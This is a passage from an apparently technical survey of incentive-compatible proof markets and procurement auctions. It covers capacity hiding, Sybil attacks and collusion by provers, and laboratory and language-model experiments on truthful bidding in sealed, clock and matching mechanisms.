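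Making this auction truthful is expensive. Users pay 36 and prover 1 receives 4, so the other 32 goes to neither side. The auction also excludes prover 2, which could have made two proofs worth 9 each at a cost of 1 each, so the total value created is 40 instead of 56.

### The gain from hiding capacity

The proof of truthfulness takes capacity as given. Suppose prover 1 declares a capacity of 1 instead of 4. It gets one task worth 10, prover 2 gets the next two, and prover 3's batch now starts with the fourth task, which is also worth 10. Prover 3's cost of 10 no longer rules it out, so it becomes the excluded prover and sets the price at 10. Prover 1 makes one proof and earns 10.

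| Capacity prover 1 declares | Highest value in prover 3's batch | Price per proof | Prover 1's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, the truth | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If prover 1 withholds only one or two units, it just loses work, because prover 3 remains too expensive. The lie is profitable only if it moves valuable enough tasks into a more expensive prover's batch and the higher price makes up for the lost work. Here prover 2 gains more than prover 1, since it makes two proofs at a profit of 9 each. The users lose, because only three get proofs and each pays 10. The total value created falls from 40 to 28.

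Wang and colleagues prove that a prover that understates its capacity by any amount would do worse than if it had been honest, given some bids by users and other provers. For example, if every task were worth exactly the next prover's cost, withholding capacity could not raise the price. They conclude that a prover has to know the other bids to be sure of gaining, and they propose ways to make this harder. Provers could submit their capacities before users submit their bids, or keep the same declared capacity for several rounds. The coordinator could also keep bids encrypted until the auction closes.

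These remedies work if provers lie only when they are certain to gain, which Wang and colleagues assume. A prover that cares about average profit needs much less information to decide to lie. Suppose prover 1 thinks there is a chance $q$ that the other bids are as in the example, and that otherwise the price will be 1 whatever it declares. Declaring a capacity of 1 brings it $10q + (1-q)$ on average, which is more than 4 if $q$ is above one third. Fixing its capacity for many rounds would not stop it from lying if such bids turned up in more than a third of them. Wang and colleagues leave provers that maximise average profit to future work.

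Collateral deters the opposite lie, in which a prover declares more capacity than it has. Each prover deposits its declared capacity times the largest refund a user can claim. If the refund limit is 12, prover 1 must deposit 48 to declare a capacity of 4. If it doesn't deliver, it loses the deposit and the affected users get refunds. Collateral doesn't deter a prover from hiding capacity, because that prover delivers everything it promised. The deposit may even encourage hiding, since declaring a capacity of 1 ties up only 12.

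### False identities and collusion

Even in a truthful auction, a prover that controls several accounts may gain from a Sybil attack, in which one of its bids sets the price for another. *Adversarial Procurement in Blockchains* (Bahrani, Neuder and Weinberg, 2026) cites a proof that, among standard single-item auctions, only the second-price auction with symmetric tie-breaking is safe from such attacks.

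In Prooφ, a prover can pose as a user. Suppose three users value a proof at 10 and the rest at 2, and the provers' costs are 0, 2 and 9, with the same capacities as before. Under honest bidding, prover 1 sells four proofs at a price of 2, for a profit of 8. If prover 1 adds four fake tasks with bids of 9, prover 3 becomes the excluded prover and the price rises to 9. Prover 1 receives 36 but pays 27 for the three fake tasks that the auction selects, so its profit is 9. It gains only 1, while the price for genuine users rises from 2 to 9.

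A prover can also bid as two separate provers. Suppose three tasks are worth 10 and five are worth 3, with the same provers. The auction normally excludes Prover 2. If Prover 2 bids as two provers with a capacity of 1 each and costs of 2 and 3, the auction excludes only the second. The first makes one proof at a price of 3, for a profit of 1. Wang and colleagues show that whenever such a split is profitable, it increases the total value created, because it brings in work the auction would otherwise leave out.

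Reward sharing gives workers a more obvious reason to use false names. If three workers share a reward of 12 equally, the cheapest worker, whose cost is 1, could submit its solution again under another name. Each share would fall from 4 to 3, but that worker would collect two shares and raise its profit from 3 to 5 without doing any more work. To prevent this, the client would have to link each payment to a separate computation.

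Provers can also collude without a false identity. In the eight-task example, prover 2 does no work and sets prover 1's price at 1. If prover 2 reported a cost of 5, prover 1's profit would rise from 4 to 20, and the two could share the extra 16. A report of 9 would raise prover 1's profit to 36. But if prover 2 reported more than 9, it would be too expensive for its batch, and prover 1 would become the excluded prover and earn nothing.

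Hiding the users' bids makes this riskier because the provers no longer know where the limit is. Wang and colleagues prove that two provers with different costs cannot be certain of gaining by changing their bids together. The provers could still leave a margin, for instance by reporting 5 when they expect the limit to be around 9. If all the provers collude, the market effectively has a single seller, and hiding the bids does not help.

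### Provers that may refuse to deliver

Some provers may earn more from a missing proof than from making one. If a blockchain cannot continue without the proof, someone who profits from the delay might bribe the prover to switch off its machines. Bahrani and colleagues ask how a buyer should guard against this when some provers follow the rules and the rest may do anything. They assume that making a proof costs every prover the same publicly known amount, which they use as the unit of money, so the provers have nothing to report.

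Bahrani and colleagues recommend choosing one leader at random, who always makes the proof, and asking each of $k$ backups to make it with probability $s$. The buyer pays a total of $1+ks$ if the leader delivers, however many copies arrive, and nothing otherwise. The buyer could also pay enough provers to be sure of including an honest one, but with 100 provers, 50 of them untrustworthy, this would mean paying 51.

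Suppose there are 100 provers, 50 of them untrustworthy, and a missing proof costs the buyer 1,000. The buyer asks each of the 99 provers other than the leader to act as a backup about 8.8% of the time, and pays about 9.8 in total. In the worst case, the leader is untrustworthy and all 50 untrustworthy provers refuse to deliver. The 50 honest provers are then all idle about 1% of the time, so the buyer again loses about 9.8 on average. The backups have to keep their decisions secret until the deadline, or an attacker could wait for a moment when all the honest ones were idle.

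The best version of this mechanism costs at most one proof more than the best possible mechanism of any kind. Deposits that provers lose for not delivering can reduce the cost further. But honest backups are not paid for the work they do while the leader refuses, and the model does not cover how to choose among provers with different private costs.

### How operating proof markets pay

Existing markets mostly use simpler payment rules. Gong et al. and Bahrani et al. describe the company Succinct's market as a contest, in which provers spend money to improve their chance of winning a prize. Succinct's *Auction Walkthrough* explains that the network launched with a simple reverse auction and might adopt the contest later. The company's current documentation uses the contest's name but still describes a reverse auction. In an example from Succinct's *Proof Contests*, two provers bid 60 and 70,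 and the lower bidder gets the job and is paid 60, before fees.

This is a first-price auction, so provers have a reason to exaggerate their costs. As in Prooφ, provers must put up a deposit, and they lose some or all of it if they miss the deadline. According to Succinct's *Overview*, a larger deposit lets a prover take part in more auctions at once, so the deposit also limits how much capacity a prover can claim.

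In Boundless, another proof market, the price rises from a minimum to a maximum, both set by the customer, and the first prover to accept gets the job at the current price. Provers will wait until the price is above their cost, just as they would exaggerate their cost in a first-price auction, although Boundless argues on its *proof lifecycle* page that the customer gets the best price because the price only goes up. Veridise (2026), a security firm that audited the code, confirms that provers must also deposit collateral and forfeit it if the proof is late.

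Lagrange's market is closer to the research designs. It is a double auction in which provers state their available capacity and their cost per unit of computation, and Lagrange claims on its *DARA* page that threshold payments make it truthful. Such payments can make provers report their costs honestly, but Prooφ shows that an auction that is truthful in cost may still reward a prover for hiding capacity. Cysic's software measures each prover's hardware and decides whether it can finish a job before the deadline, so the prover chooses only a price and does not report its speed.

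Other designs do not use cost reports. In 2024, Wang and colleagues described a market called Gevulot that pays randomly selected provers a fixed fee per task. *An Ethereum Prover Market Proposal* proposes a market for the Ethereum blockchain in which anyone who submits a proof could collect part of a prize. This design resembles the sharing rules of Gong and colleagues and would need similar protection against copied proofs and false names.

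Pay-as-bid rules have an advantage when provers do not trust whoever runs the auction. Prooφ assumes a trustworthy coordinator, and its encrypted bids make it harder for provers to check the result. Succinct runs its auctions on its own servers, outside the blockchain. Under a second-price rule, Succinct could lower the winner's pay by inventing a rival bid, but this would not work under a pay-as-bid rule because the winner is paid the amount it bid.

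## Whether participants report truthfully in practice

A worker may not realize that honesty is its best strategy, even when this has been proved. It may report falsely because it can gain by lying, because it wrongly thinks it can, or because it is mistaken about its own ability. Most experiments look for the second cause. Experimenters tell each participant exactly what winning is worth, then run a mechanism in which no one can gain by lying. Economists usually call such a mechanism strategy-proof, another name for DSIC.

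Most of the laboratory evidence comes from second-price auctions in which participants bid to buy. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder does best by bidding their true value. Bidding above that value is like understating cost in a procurement auction, because both raise the chance of winning but risk a loss.

### People in second-price auctions

Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, found that 62% of bids in their second-price auctions were above the bidder's value and 8% were below it. Only 30% were within five cents of it.

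*Efficiency in Second-Price Auctions*, a re-analysis of the same data, finds that people overbid as often late in the experiment as early on. The auctions still became more efficient because the overbids became more alike. If everyone exaggerates by the same amount, the person who values the item most still wins.

Overbidding is hard to unlearn because it loses money only when the best rival bid falls between the bidder's true value and their bid. Similarly, understating cost in a procurement auction loses money only when the best rival bid falls between the reported cost and the true cost.

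Advice helps some people bid truthfully. In a version of the auction with several units for sale, Masuda, Mikami and colleagues (2020, *The net effect of advice on strategy-proof mechanisms*) found that 20% of participants bid truthfully without advice, compared with 47% of those who were told that the auction was strategy-proof. The advice had more effect on people who had answered every quiz question about the rules correctly, which suggests that a person can understand the payment rules without seeing that truthful bidding is best.

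### Obvious strategy-proofness

Suppose a worker in a sealed second-price reverse auction has a cost of 40, and the buyer will pay at most 100. The worker might consider reporting 35 instead of 40. The best result of reporting 35 is to win at a price of 100, for a profit of 60, while the worst result of reporting 40 is to lose and earn nothing. Reporting 40 is still the dominant strategy, but to see this the worker has to compare the two reports against each possible rival report.

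Suppose the buyer uses a descending clock auction instead. The price starts at 100 and falls, and workers can quit at any time but cannot return. The last one left gets the job at the price where the last rival quit. A worker whose cost is 40 does best to stay in until the price reaches 40. At 60, for example, quitting earns nothing, while staying in until 40 may earn a profit and can't lose money. Once the price is below 40, staying in can't earn more than quitting. The worker can work this out without predicting what its rivals will do.

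Shengwu Li (2017) formalizes this difference in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*. A strategy is obviously dominant if, wherever another strategy first departs from it, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of continuing. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every participant has such a strategy. Only the clock auction meets this standard, although the same worker wins at the same price in both auctions if everyone plays their dominant strategy.

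Li proves that these are exactly the strategies that a person could recognise as dominant if they knew which results each action might lead to, but couldn't make inferences such as "if reporting 35 would win the job at 60, then reporting 40 would too".

Li also proves that a buyer can carry out an obviously strategy-proof rule by making only promises that the affected worker could detect it breaking. Even if the buyer invents a rival during the clock auction, a worker with a cost of 40 still does best to stay in until the price reaches 40. In a sealed second-price auction, a worker that expects an invented bid has reason to exaggerate its cost, so its false report need not be a mistake.

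The theory covers procurement when each worker can do one job and has one private cost. *Online Appendix for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2019) describes the obviously strategy-proof mechanisms for such problems as hybrids of rising-price auctions and falling-price procurement auctions, apart from a corner case.

### Testing the clock

Li tested the idea on 144 people at Ohio State University, in fixed groups of four. Eighteen groups played ten rounds of the sealed second-price auction, and the other eighteen played ten rounds of a clock auction with a rising price. Each group then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar variant, in which the winner also paid a random markup of up to $3 that nobody knew in advance. Li used the variant to test whether people do better with a clock only because they have seen such auctions before.

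The table shows the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which would be zero if everyone played the dominant strategy:

| Auction | Rounds | Sealed bids | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| With random markup | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| With random markup | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

These errors are large, since a winner in the standard auction would expect to make only about $4 if everyone played well.

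Mistakes also occurred in a much simpler task. Four people took turns, in order of priority, to receive one of four cash prizes of known size. When they had to rank the prizes in advance, 36% of games ended differently from how they would have if everyone had followed the dominant strategy of putting larger prizes first. When they chose a prize on their turn, only 7% did. Mistakes were no less common when Li later repeated the task once with 404 new participants and prizes twelve times as large, with figures of 40% and 8%.

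A clock auction differs from a sealed one in several ways, and Li's experiment changes them all at once. In *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch separate these differences by repeating Li's two auctions in Berlin and adding three intermediate versions, with 64 to 72 people in each of the five. In one of the added versions, people submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock play them out, with no further chance to act. This auction is not obviously strategy-proof, because people still choose a single bid in advance.

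After the first three rounds, just showing bidders the clock accounted for about half of the improvement from the sealed auction to the full clock auction. Letting them bid live accounted for another 12%, too little to distinguish from chance. Letting live bidders see how many rivals remained accounted for almost 40%, though in theory it should make no difference. In the ordinary sealed auction, about 40% of bids eventually exceeded the bidder's value by more than €1, compared with less than 20% in each of the other versions.

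Live bidding reduced errors in the first round, as Li's theory predicts, but not in the variant with a random markup. The clock therefore helps mostly for reasons other than the one given by the definition of obvious strategy-proofness. A buyer that needs sealed reports might get much of the clock's benefit by replaying them to the workers as a falling price.

### Language models in sealed and clock auctions

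Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran the same comparison with language models as bidders. Each auction had three bidders, with values drawn at random from $0 to $49. They chose four older models that still made mistakes, and analysed 150 sealed bids from each under the standard rules. The clock version did not reveal when rivals dropped out. The table shows the average difference between bid and value:

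| Model | Sealed bids | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

The models bid too low on average, whereas people usually bid too high. This may be because the models' most common written plan was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only when winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o bid between 82% and 88% of its value whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid.

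Explaining the rule reduced the errors. Under the standard description, sealed bids missed the value by an average of $3.20 in either direction. Adding that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, but not what it pays, cut this to $1.95. Explaining what happens after a winning bid and after a losing bid cut it to $1.29. Asking the models to think about what their rivals would do increased the error from $3.16 to $3.93. The two reductions narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance once Zhu and colleagues correct for all twenty prompts they tried.

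A model's written plan was a poor guide to whether its bids had improved. Bids were better after the first explanation, but none of the 600 plans written after it repeated the reason it was safe to be honest.

Under the standard rules, bids from four newer models, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, differed from their values by only 3 cents on average. But when Zhu and colleagues reworded the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In many plans it mistook the auction for a first-price auction and correctly derived the best bid for that format. The rewording did not affect the two GPT models. A buyer that relies on software agents to report truthfully should therefore test the exact wording it plans to use.

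Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, include a smaller test of a sealed second-price auction with three bidders. They ran 30 trials with each of two models from the Llama family. The bidder with the highest value won every time, but the two models' winning bids were very different:

| Model | Highest-value bidder won | Winning bid exactly truthful | Range of winning bids |
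|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 75 to 100 |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | always 90 |

The winner's true value was 90. If the other two bidders reported their values of 40 and 65, any bid from 75 to 100 would have won at a price of 65, so the first model's errors would not have changed the result or the price. A buyer looking only at the winner and the price would not have noticed them. Counting only exact bids also treats a bid of 89 as no better than a bid of 75, and 30 repetitions with the same winning value are weak evidence of how either model would bid in other auctions.

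### Language models in matching markets

Matching markets assign people to places without using prices. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash act as applicants ranking five places, such as jobs or schools. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, mechanism, scenario and set of preferences. Every applicant knew everyone's preferences, which makes it easier to find a lie that helps.

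The measure of truthful reporting is the share of applicants who submit their true ranking. In deferred acceptance, applicants apply to places in order of preference and each place holds on to the best applicant so far, so honesty is a dominant strategy. An efficiency-adjusted version gets some applicants better places, but applicants can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking. In random serial dictatorship, applicants choose places in random order, and honesty is also a dominant strategy.

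| Mechanism | Can a lie pay? | Language models truthful | People truthful in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | no | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | sometimes | 87% | about 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | no | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The first two rows use the same preferences for people and models. The comparison in the third is looser, because the instructions differed.

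The models often misreported under the Boston mechanism, where places accept applicants immediately and an honest ranking can backfire. This suggests they were not just copying the ranking from the prompt, which could score 100% without any understanding. Honesty is the dominant strategy in top trading cycles, where applicants in effect swap the places at which they have priority, but Gemini's truthful share there was mostly between 70% and 90%. Across both models, the truthful share was about four percentage points lower when the prompt described a job market instead of a school or nursery market with the same structure.

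### Which cause an experiment can detect

In the second-price and clock auctions, a false report can't increase a participant's profit within a single round, and participants can't be mistaken about their own value because the experimenter tells them what it is. The remaining cause is that they don't understand the rules or what follows from them, although people may also want to win for its own sake. Masuda and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of this failure to understand, because they changed only the explanation, and the bids changed.

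Hoshino and colleagues can also observe lies that benefit the applicant under the Boston mechanism and the efficiency-adjusted version. But only certain applicants could gain by lying in the efficiency-adjusted markets, so we can't tell from the 87% figure alone how many beneficial lies the models missed.

None of these experiments can detect a worker's mistaken belief about their own ability. Detecting one would require measuring the success rate the worker declares, the rate they privately believe they have, and the rate they achieve. Suppose a worker declares a success rate of 90%, privately believes it is 70%, and then completes half of a long series of tasks. The gap between 90% and 70% is a lie or a misunderstanding of the rules, and the gap between 70% and 50% is overconfidence. An experimenter could measure the private belief with a separate scoring rule that doesn't affect who gets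 the work. To tell a lie from a misunderstanding, the experimenter would also need to know whether declaring a higher rate could raise the worker's pay.

### From buying to procurement

For a single job with a private cost, the results on buying should carry over fairly well, because a procurement auction is an ordinary auction with the roles of buyer and seller reversed. If people make the same mistakes in procurement, they will understate their costs, which lowers the buyer's price and sometimes leaves the winner with a loss. The older language models would instead overstate their costs and raise the price. The experiments above had people and models buying items or applying for places, so they don't show whether either would behave this way as sellers.

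Singer and Mittal came closer to a direct test by collecting bids from workers on Mechanical Turk. But nobody knew the workers' true costs for the tasks, so the data cannot show how many bids were truthful.

There is much less evidence on whether participants report their ability truthfully. Bidders in these experiments are given their value on a screen or in a prompt, while a worker has to estimate its chance of success. Doing the work gives the worker feedback on its estimate, which an overbidder rarely gets. But if a worker expects to fail one time in ten, a single failure is little evidence that its estimate was wrong.

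A clock may also help less when pay depends on results. In the earlier auction for a task worth 210, an honest worker with a 90% chance of success had an expected profit of 19 but would lose 170 if it failed. Suppose the buyer ran that auction with a clock, raising the amount the winner owes until only one worker was left. The worst result of staying in honestly could still be a large loss, while a worker that quit would lose nothing, so honesty would not be obviously dominant. The worker would have to trust its estimate of its own chance of success and weigh the possible gain against the possible loss. None of these experiments tests how well people or language models do that.
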